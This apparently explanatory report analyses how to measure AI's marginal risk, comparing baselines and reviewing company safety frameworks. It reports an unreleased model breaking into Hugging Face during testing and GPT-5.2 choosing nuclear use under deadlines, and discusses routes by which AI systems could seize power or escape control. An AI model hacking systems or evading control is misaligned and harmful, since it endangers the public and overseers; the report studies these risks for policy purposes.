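Quilcaille and colleagues present their results as evidence for lawsuits, but warn that deaths and economic losses are harder to attribute than heat because they also depend on who is exposed and how vulnerable those people are. AI's effect on a war is even harder to attribute, because no tested model can simulate world politics without AI the way climate models simulate the atmosphere without emissions. Any figure for AI's share of the risk therefore rests largely on judgement.

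### When AI's own harms interact

AI can interact with a danger that would exist without it, but several harms from AI could also make one another worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explores how this might end in an existential catastrophe. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more harm than they would separately. According to the Cascade Institute's *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis* (2023), European leaders popularised the word in the 2010s while facing simultaneous crises over migration, finance and Brexit.

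Bales's model consists of three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several kinds of harm that it is natural and useful to consider separately.
- INTERACTION: Together, these will do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: The combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

The model assumes that AI becomes far more capable and widespread, but many governments and companies still share power. Change is slow enough for people to respond, at least with the help of AI tools, and no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. The argument should therefore interest people who doubt that a superintelligent system will suddenly seize control. Bales doesn't argue for these conditions, so the model describes what could happen if they hold.

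HARMS is the easiest claim to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. The claim can be true even if some of these never happen. When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, language models had only rudimentary hacking skills, but those skills have improved greatly since.

For INTERACTION, Bales argues that some harms would weaken society's ability to deal with the rest, in four ways:

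- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and guarded homes, and so have less reason to fix the problems.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong.

Each mechanism is plausible, but Bales doesn't estimate how large its effect is. "Much worse than the sum" is a claim about size, so the paper makes INTERACTION credible without showing that it is true.

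Bales describes three routes to CATASTROPHE. A small group could gain lasting power over everyone else. People could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could regain control. Or AI systems could seize power more easily if people had already given them much of it and institutions were too weak to resist. Bales calls these routes speculative and says only that they deserve further study.

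CATASTROPHE also allows for cases where the interactions made no difference to whether the catastrophe happened. If AI surveillance alone were enough to keep a dictator in power forever, all three claims could be true even though preventing the other harms would not have averted the catastrophe. Anyone using the model to choose policies also needs to ask which interactions they could break, and whether that would be enough.

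The baseline is simpler here than in the example with tension. Every harm Bales lists comes at least partly from AI, so a world without AI would not have the extra damage caused when these harms interact. All of that damage therefore counts towards AI's marginal risk. But Bales adds that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. AI would then be worsening a background risk, as in the example with tension.

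### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways a catastrophe could develop. Under the decisive hypothesis, a very powerful AI system causes it abruptly. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

She illustrates the second with an imagined world in 2040. AI has spread false information, made surveillance routine and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and people riot because they no longer trust the news or their governments. Countries are too busy with their own troubles to cooperate, and they drift into wars.

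AI can contribute to a collapse that something else triggers. ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after global disasters, mentions on its page *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks* that a severe solar storm could cause widespread power cuts and further damage. If such a storm started the collapse, people might blame only the storm. Rothman and Greenland compare this mistake to thinking that a switch is the only cause of a light coming on. The wiring and the bulb are causes too, but people notice the switch because it acts last. Comparing the same storm in worlds with and without AI would show what AI contributed.

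Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites the global disruption from COVID-19. The pandemic showed how quickly a crisis can spread, but not that the world would be unable to recover. The same connections helped countries share research and vaccines. Her argument is therefore more convincing for a global catastrophe than for an existential one, and she allows for this weaker reading.

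The two hypotheses call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh suggests central oversight of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share warnings to prevent an accumulated one. Those bodies would need to know when the damage was approaching a dangerous threshold. She acknowledges that researchers still have to build models of these feedbacks and test them against history and experiments.

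### Telling interaction from coincidence

Two dangers that grow at the same time don't necessarily interact. If AI adds 1 percentage point to a background risk of 1% and tension adds 2, the risk with both is 4% if neither affects the other. Only a risk above 4% would show that they make each other worse.

Showing that two causes interact requires comparing their combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. ALLFED says that COVID-19 restrictions and locust swarms together raised food stress "far more than either event on its own might have done", but it compares the combined effect only with each separate effect, and its page gives no measurements. If the restrictions alone raised food stress by 2% and the locusts alone by 3%, a combined rise of 4% would be more than either effect but less than their sum. A researcher could look for an interaction by comparing food stress in regions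 that had locusts, strict lockdowns, both or neither.

The result also depends on whether the researcher adds or multiplies risks, as *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* explains. In Rothman and Greenland's cancer example, drinking alone triples the rate and smoking alone quadruples it. People who do both have 12 times the rate of people who do neither, which is exactly what multiplying the risks predicts. Adding them predicts only 6 times the rate. Addition is the better test here because policymakers want to know how many cancers or catastrophes a change would prevent.

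Two causes can interact even when their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives the example of two people, one who falls ill after either of two exposures and one who falls ill only after both. Each exposure alone makes one person ill and both together make two people ill, so the effects seem to add up, even though the second person's illness requires the combination.

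Nobody can observe all four combinations of AI and tension, each present or absent, for a global catastrophe, but researchers can test parts of the chain. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when it faced a deadline, so pressure may have changed its behavior. But without human players for comparison, the games can't show whether pressure is more dangerous with AI than without it. An experiment that gave officials calm and tense scenarios, each with and without an AI adviser, would supply all four combinations. Forecasters could also estimate the risk for each combination, though their estimates would show only whether they expect AI and tension to interact.

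### Interactions that reduce harm

Bales mentions several ways one effect of AI could limit another. A dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and AI could make governments more capable. A polycrisis might also make people warier of an AI takeover, although Bales doubts that this would outweigh the damage to institutions. Bales leaves these effects out of the main argument because the paper is about how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable for describing a threat, but it means we can't tell from the model whether AI's effects make one another worse on balance.

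Whether AI is dangerous at all can depend on the direction of the interaction. In the next table, the risk is always 1% with neither cause, 2% with AI alone and 3% with tension alone. Only the risk with both causes varies.

| Risk with both | Interaction | AI adds in a calm world | AI adds in a tense world | Shapley share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | +4 points | +1 point | +5 points | +3 points |
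| 4% | 0 | +1 point | +1 point | +1 point |
| 2.5% | −1.5 points | +1 point | −0.5 points | +0.25 points |

The last row could describe a world where AI causes occasional accidents in calm years but helps leaders check false alarms in a crisis. Lee and Wu's method would not suit this case because it assumes that no cause ever protects anyone. The Shapley share would also mislead a government in the tense world. The share is positive, which suggests that AI adds to the danger, but removing AI there would raise the risk from 2.5% to 3%.

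## Should AI be compared with a world without AI or with the AI already in use?

Most of the calculations so far compare a world with AI to one without it. A company about to release a new model is deciding only whether to add that model to a world that will have AI either way. The company can compare its model with a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI, or with a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models people can already use.

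Suppose a criminal group's attacks succeed 10% of the time with only the internet and 15% of the time with an AI model that anyone can download. A company's new model would raise the rate to 15.5%. That is an increase of 5.5 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline but only 0.5 over the post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct, but the larger one includes the 5 points that the downloadable model had already added, so only the smaller one measures what the new release would change.

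### The six-step framework

Regulators made similar comparisons before modern AI. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must pose no more risk than the best existing ones. In AI policy, later papers usually cite Kapoor and colleagues, whose 2024 paper on open models focused on marginal risk.

Governments were then deciding how to regulate open models, and Kapoor and colleagues thought that researchers were talking past one another. One researcher might call a model a threat because it gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another might call it harmless because the same information was already on the internet. Researchers also grouped very different dangers under one heading, such as "cybersecurity". The framework asks them to assess one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps, and Kapoor and colleagues worked through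 two examples.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers or states search for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Firms use several layers of security and pay people who report flaws | Websites can take the images down |
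| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Many real cases, and non-experts can now do it easily |
| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Some models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is hard |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

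They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. The first conclusion is now out of date because AI has become much better at hacking since February 2024. Marginal risk needs to be reassessed whenever models or defences change.

The framework doesn't specify which baseline to use. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with older technologies, closed models or hypothetical alternatives, such as offering the same model only through the company's own service. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses older technologies as its baseline, advising policymakers to ask whether AI models bring risks beyond those society is used to from technologies such as search engines.

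Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine whether a model should be released. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, misses dangers nobody has thought of, and can't make companies coordinate.

### The case for comparing with existing AI

A company or regulator deciding on a release needs to know what the release would change. In the example of the criminal group, blocking the new model would lower the success rate by only half a point, because the criminals would go back to the model they could already download. If the new model were no better for crime than the old one, blocking it would achieve nothing, and honest users would lose its other improvements. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats the added risk as minimal when an open model only copies abilities that are already easy to get elsewhere. It reserves the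 most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

A post-AI baseline can also show that a new model lowers risk. Suppose criminals succeed 10% of the time without AI and 15% of the time with a company's current model. The company then replaces that model with one that has better safeguards, and criminals who use the new one succeed 12% of the time. If they can't keep using the old model, the replacement lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. Compared with a world without AI, the new model would appear to raise the risk by 2 points.

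Comparisons with a world without AI are also becoming harder to make in experiments. An uplift study needs a group that works without AI, but search engines now answer many questions with AI-written text, so participants given "only the internet" may be using AI anyway. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that comparing a new language model with other available ones, instead of with the web, could be valuable for decisions about releasing that model.

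This assumes that attackers know about the existing model and could use it as well as the new one. If they have never heard of it, or can't get it to run, an equally capable model from a famous company could add a lot of risk.

### How small increases add up

Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that with post-AI baselines every new model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 1% without AI, and each release raises it by a tenth over the release before:

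yearly risk after *n* releases = 1% × 1.1ⁿ

| Release | Yearly risk | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 5th | 1.61% | 0.15 points | 0.61 points |
| 10th | 2.59% | 0.24 points | 1.59 points |
| 20th | 6.73% | 0.61 points | 5.73 points |

After ten releases, the yearly risk is about 2.6%. If it stayed there, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 23%, compared with 10% at the original level. The tenth developer could still truthfully say its model added less than a quarter of a percentage point to the yearly risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that comparing new models with existing ones could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, as happens when risk rises by a constant percentage.

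The ten small increases add up to 1.59 points, the same increase found by comparing with the world before AI. Measuring each increase against the AI already in use therefore loses no information as long as somebody keeps the total. But if each company checks only its own increase against a limit, the total can go unchecked.

Such a limit is also easy to get around. If a company may add up to 0.2 points with each release, it can split a model that would add 0.3 into two versions that add 0.15 each. Releases also accumulate faster when more companies make them. One company that releases two models a year takes five years to make ten releases, while five such companies take one year.

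The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) similarly warns against ignoring small chances in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose that each of the many components in a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing and causing a catastrophe. Engineers who ignored such chances would soon have a catastrophe, because many reactors with many components would together run the risk a million times.

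The risk creeps up only if each new release adds to it. If ten companies released equally capable models, the first might raise the risk from 1% to 1.1% and the other nine might leave it there. Comparing those nine with a post-AI baseline would then correctly show that they added no risk.

### When each developer says its release changed nothing

Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models on the same day, and either model would be enough for a terrorist group to make a pathogen. Each release has a marginal risk of zero when measured against a baseline that includes the other, because the terrorists would have used the other model. Each developer can therefore say that its release changed nothing, even though there would have been no attack if neither model had been released.

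Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined, meaning that it has more causes than it needs. Removing only one of the models prevents nothing, so their shares add up to zero, whereas the shares in the earlier example of AI and international tension added up to more than 100%.

Parfit imagines two people, X and Y, shooting him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. If only the effects of each single act mattered, neither X nor Y would have done anything wrong, which he considers absurd. He proposes that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

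This needs a limit, or everyone would share the guilt. Parfit would also have survived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. With the two AI models, that group is the two developers, without a third whose model was harmless.

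Parfit shows that dividing responsibility equally can lead to bad decisions, which is a reason not to give each developer half of the harm, even though that might seem simpler. Suppose four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth could either join them or go alone to save ten other people. The fifth person's equal share of the joint rescue would be 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the four would save all the miners anyway, so if the fifth joined them, ten fewer people would be saved.

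Some courts also consider more than whether the harm would have happened without a given party. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who falls ill after working in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have caused the disease, and note that some courts would hold every mine liable.

### Parfit's change of mind

Four years later, in the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) decided that he had been wrong to appeal to groups. He now distinguished what a person should have done given all the facts from what they should have done given what they had reason to believe, and held that only the second matters for blame. If X didn't know that Y was about to shoot, X had every reason to think that X's own shot would kill, and is to blame for firing it. If the two agreed in advance to shoot, each is to blame for making the other's shot more likely.

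The case is hardest when each person expects the other to shoot and they have made no agreement. Parfit argues that holding fire can't make the outcome worse, and that it saves the victim if the other person holds fire too. Even the slightest chance of that is reason enough not to shoot.

AI developers can reply that holding back a model has a cost. Parfit recognises that even a small cost changes the problem, because someone who holds back alone then makes things slightly worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release by either developer does 100 units of harm, and that each developer that holds back deprives users of 1 unit of benefit. If *p* is the chance that the other developer will also hold back, holding back is worthwhile when

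*p* × 100 > 1

So a developer should hold back if it sees more than a 1% chance that its rival will do the same. A developer that treats its rival's release as certain has set *p*, the chance that the rival holds back, to zero, and will always conclude that it may as well go ahead. But developers can raise *p* by making agreements, supporting a law that binds them both, or showing restraint first.

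Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in baselines that include models competitors are expected to release. Each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, which would help make the forecast come true. Every company could also use the forecast as an excuse.

*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a later philosophical chapter, also rejects Parfit's original appeal to groups but focuses on people's intentions instead. This works well for two murderers but less well for AI companies, which seldom intend the harm their models might do. A company that releases a dangerous model to keep up with a rival may sincerely hope nobody misuses it. Parfit's later approach is more useful here because it depends on what the company had reason to expect and whether restraint had any chance of working.

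### With more than two developers

Overdetermination can also be partial. Suppose several developers are each trying to build an AI system that could take control of the world. Each has an independent 50% chance of succeeding, and the first to succeed prevents the others from doing so. Whoever builds it, there is a 20% chance that the system is hostile and causes a catastrophe. With *n* developers,

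risk = (1 − 0.5ⁿ) × 20%

| Developers | Total risk | Added by one more developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points |
| 2 | 15% | 5 points |
| 3 | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 18.75% | 1.25 points |

Each of the four developers can take the other three as given and calculate that it adds 1.25 percentage points of risk. These figures add up to 5 points, but the developers together create a risk of 18.75%, so none of them counts the other 13.75 points. Even the 1.25 points are small only by comparison, since they amount to a one-in-eighty chance of catastrophe.

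The excuse is much weaker when the individual risks are small and independent. If four companies each ran a project with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 3.9%, and the fourth project would add 0.97 percentage points, nearly all of its own risk. But the risks may not be independent, because AI companies use similar methods. If there were a 1% chance that a shared method was unsafe, and any project using it would then cause a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1% whether one company used it or all four did, so each of the four could again claim to have added nothing.

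More developers could also make everyone less careful. Suppose a fourth developer made them all hurry, and this raised the chance of building a hostile system from 20% to 25%. The total risk would rise from 17.5% to about 23.4%, so the fourth developer would add about 5.9 percentage points, instead of the 1.25 we would calculate if we assumed the others' behaviour stayed the same.

### Models that nobody can recall

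Comparing a new open model with an existing closed one can be misleading even if both have the same abilities. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can block a dangerous user or shut the model down. Kapoor and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes an open model's weights (its trained parameters), it can't revoke existing copies, and users can share them.

Suppose a closed model and an open one each add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk, and their developers discover the danger after one year. The closed model's developer withdraws it, so it adds about half a point in total. The open model keeps adding risk, reaching about 2.5 points after five years. But closed models aren't automatically safe, and Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to check how well these models' safeguards work.

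An open model's danger can also grow after its release, because users can remove its safeguards by training it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open model built to reason through problems step by step. If users can get around its safeguards, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical. The framework calls for developers to decide in advance what changes should trigger new tests. Developers couldn't recall the model at that point, but new tests would help society prepare.

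Every open release becomes a lasting part of the post-AI baseline. If the next developer only has to show that its model is at most slightly more dangerous than the last open one, the baseline can rise with each release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls this a "slippery slope" and says approval of open models must not depend on such comparisons.

Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, so restricting a later model of equal ability may do little good. Comparing a new model with existing AI is therefore most reasonable when the dangerous ability is already freely available. The developer that first makes the ability available can't use that comparison as a defence, and has the most reason to consider a world without the ability.

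### Reporting both baselines, fixing a year or limiting the total

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, reveal more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could go further and report results for both baselines. In the example of creeping risk, the tenth developer would report an increase of 0.24 points over the previous release and 1.59 points over the world before AI. Readers could then see how much the release changed the risk and how far it had risen overall, though publishing the figures wouldn't oblige anyone to stop.

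Another remedy is to compare every new model with the technology of a fixed year, such as 2023, so that the baseline can't creep upwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, said in a 2025 report that a fixed baseline could handicap developers that keep to it while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also warned that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep", and it left the choice open. Its members would profit from looser rules, but the objection to a fixed baseline has some force, because the total risk could rise if careful companies lose customers to careless ones.

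A fixed-year baseline is also a poor substitute for a world without AI. A 2023 baseline already includes a capable chatbot, because GPT-4 came out in March of that year. As with any before-and-after comparison, an analyst using it would also attribute to AI the dangers that have grown since then for other reasons, unless they hold only AI at its 2023 level and let everything else change.

A limit on total risk would deal with creeping most directly. If the limit in the earlier example were 2% a year, the seventh release would be the last, with the risk at 1.95%. The eighth would add less than 0.2 percentage points, but that would take the risk to 2.14%. Koessler and colleagues note that setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

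Other industries already have risk limits that don't depend on competitors' behaviour. Koessler and colleagues report that British regulators consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year. But a limit on each plant still lets the total risk grow as companies build more plants, and the same would be true of a limit on each AI model.

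A shared limit avoids that problem but doesn't settle who may use it. If the first seven releases used it all, companies would have a reason to hurry. A regulator could give each company its own allowance. US space-launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, then later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Dividing a limit among AI companies would be harder, because the danger of one company's model can depend on which other models are available.

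The total risk could also reach the limit for reasons unrelated to AI. If the background risk rose to 2%, a strict limit of 2% would rule out every model that added any risk, however useful. Limiting AI's combined contribution instead, for example to one percentage point above the risk without AI, would avoid this while still keeping small increases from adding up indefinitely.

Any such limit needs risk estimates, which Koessler and colleagues consider highly unreliable. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler's group therefore wants risk limits to inform decisions without settling them, mainly by helping companies choose which model abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. In the second epidemic survey, the middle half of the forecasts covered a 200-fold range. With that much disagreement, no one could tell whether an eighth release had raised the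 yearly risk from 1.95% to 2.14%, though a tenfold increase might be noticeable.

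## What baselines do AI companies and governments use?

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards each one requires. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users and protection against theft of the model. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, when Williams and colleagues reviewed the frameworks for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. At least six compared the risk from their own models with the risk from competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

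A company that judges its model's added danger against rival models may weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Its reasoning would be that criminals could use the rival's model anyway.

### Three judgements before lowering safeguards

To make this argument honestly, a company has to judge whether the rival's model has the dangerous ability, whether its safeguards are weaker, and whether total risk would stay about the same if the company lowered its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how the company would make these judgments.

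Companies struggle to judge even their own models' abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than earlier models, without knowing whether it had crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a rival's model is harder, because the rival may use different tests or exaggerate its results. A company that overestimates a rival's model would lower its own safeguards unnecessarily. Companies could reduce this problem by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

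Safeguards are even harder to compare. A company can send a rival's chatbot dangerous requests and count the refusals, but that won't reveal every precaution the rival took before release. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, and different techniques can protect equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work.

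The last judgement requires deciding how much extra risk matters. OpenAI uses the word "meaningfully" and Anthropic's 2025 policy used "small", but neither gave a number.

If a company got each judgement right 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%). But the errors may all be in the same direction, because a company in a race has an incentive to believe that its rival is careless and that its own safeguards are excessive.

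### When the total risk stays the same

Even if the company is right about its rival, the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

A hypothetical two-stage attack shows why the third matters. The rival's model gives a terrorist group a 50% chance of completing the first stage and a 10% chance of completing the second, while the company's model gives a 10% chance for the first and 50% for the second. Either model alone gives the group a 5% chance of success. If the company drops its safeguards because the rival has none, the group can use the better model for each stage, and its chance rises fivefold to 25%, even though the two models are equally dangerous on their own.

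The argument works even less well for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice or worsening someone's mental illness, because the number of accidents depends on how many people use the model. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year with weak safeguards and one in ten million with strong ones. The rival has weak safeguards and 10 million users, and the company has strong safeguards and 100 million users.

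| | Harmed by the rival's model | Harmed by the company's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company keeps strong safeguards | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Company copies the rival | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The argument applies poorly to loss of control too, because small, independent risks from several models add up, as in the earlier example of four companies. Williams and colleagues also warn that several escaped models might exchange code and become harder to control.

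### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". The promise concerned absolute risk, and many people understood it to apply regardless of what other developers did.

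The promise had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to any case in which a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

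In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop government hackers from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry. The newest version on Anthropic's policy page in early December was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

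The next table compares the two policies. For 2026, it covers only models able to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of them | Strong safeguards or a pause | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, with delays if needed |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Strong safeguards or a pause | Safeguards at least as good as theirs, with delays if needed |
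| A rival has weak safeguards | May lower its own | No promise to delay |
| It can't tell | Strong safeguards or a pause | No promise to delay |

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals did less, but now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. Anthropic is now free to continue in that situation, where the old policy would have kept the strong safeguards in place, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

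### Anthropic's baselines in 2026

Anthropic uses a fixed-year baseline for one threshold, on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. If a rival released a model in 2026 that could replace such a specialist, an equally capable Claude model released later would still cross the threshold, even though it would add no new capability.

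Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to cross it is to double the fastest rate of progress that Anthropic has seen over several generations of models without much help from AI, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods together normally make AI development nine times as effective each year. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, making development 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

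In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only kept progress from slowing. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly factor from nine to three, but AI tools kept it at nine. Progress would be as fast as before, but twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, because tripling every year takes two years to reach a factor of nine. Anthropic excludes such cases because the trend might just continue. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect sudden acceleration, but the danger could arrive quickly if the shortage ended.

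Anthropic doesn't state a baseline for its other thresholds. For example, it recommends that developers show their models won't make small groups "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't specify whether to assume those groups already have other AI.

Anthropic also sets rules for its own use of marginal risk. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' AI. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on its small share to justify going ahead, it must publish:

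- what it knows about rivals' models and safeguards
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve a risk report. If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company.

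These rules make it harder to obscure a high total risk by pointing to a small share of it. But Anthropic decides whether the total is high and whether the argument played a major role, and it defines neither term. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues mainly in absolute terms in its chapter on misaligned AI, for instance that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

### Five other companies

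The next table compares five other frameworks. The trigger is what would allow weaker safeguards or keep a model below a danger threshold. A dash means the GovAI review mentions no duty to publish the comparison. The last four rows show the wording as of October 2025.

| Company | Baseline | Trigger | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Rivals' models and the safeguards they are known to have | A rival's model has a dangerous ability and lacks comparable safeguards | Announce the change and share evidence that its own safeguards are still stronger |
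| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Publicly available models with weaker security | Its model's abilities are not meaningfully different | – |
| Meta (February 2025) | A world without this particular model | The catastrophe could happen without the model | – |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Current tools and information, including open models | The model adds little ability beyond these | – |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The model gives no material uplift beyond these | – |

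Google DeepMind went further in its February 2025 framework, saying that its adoption of all the precautions might depend on whether others in the field adopted them too. It dropped this sentence in September, but still says that some measures achieve little unless the whole industry adopts them.

Meta's test is the hardest for a model to fail. A model reaches Meta's "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur without it, so if two models could each enable the same catastrophe, neither might reach that level, as with the overdetermined harms discussed earlier. It is also unclear how the test applies when a model only makes a catastrophe more likely. If a model raised a group's chance of a successful attack from 10% to 50%, the attack might have succeeded without the model, even though the model made success five times as likely.

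Amazon's baseline depends on what counts as "existing tools". If the term means search engines, Amazon is comparing its models with a world before modern AI. If it includes chatbots, the baseline rises with each new release.

OpenAI sets the most detailed conditions for lowering its safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause allowing this when OpenAI introduced it.

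Requiring OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than a careless rival's may be a weak standard. If OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and the rival blocks 50%, OpenAI could fall to 55% and still be more protective, but nine times as many dangerous requests would get through (45% instead of 5%). OpenAI would then have to rely on its promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk, which sets no numerical limit. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related criticism that the sections on safeguards don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

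OpenAI applies the clause to two levels of danger. An ability is "High" if it significantly increases an existing kind of risk and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind. A new kind of risk has a baseline of zero until someone releases a model that creates it. Other developers can then compare their own models with that one.

OpenAI is changing its approach. In 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Comparing safeguards with those of rivals' released models is little help in judging this kind of danger, because the harm came from OpenAI's own testing. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" its framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,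 reports that the company thinks the existing framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks, and the announcement still linked to the 2025 framework.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' replies

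OpenAI and Anthropic argue that one company's safeguards can do little once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. The argument is good when the conditions for unchanged risk are met, but Williams and colleagues doubt that they usually are.

Cost probably matters too, although Williams and colleagues found no framework that openly gives it as a reason. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a rival that skipped the monitoring could do about a fifth more work with the same computers. But Williams and colleagues argue that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. A company that removes a safeguard may also be in a weaker position in court, because installing it showed that the company could foresee the harm.

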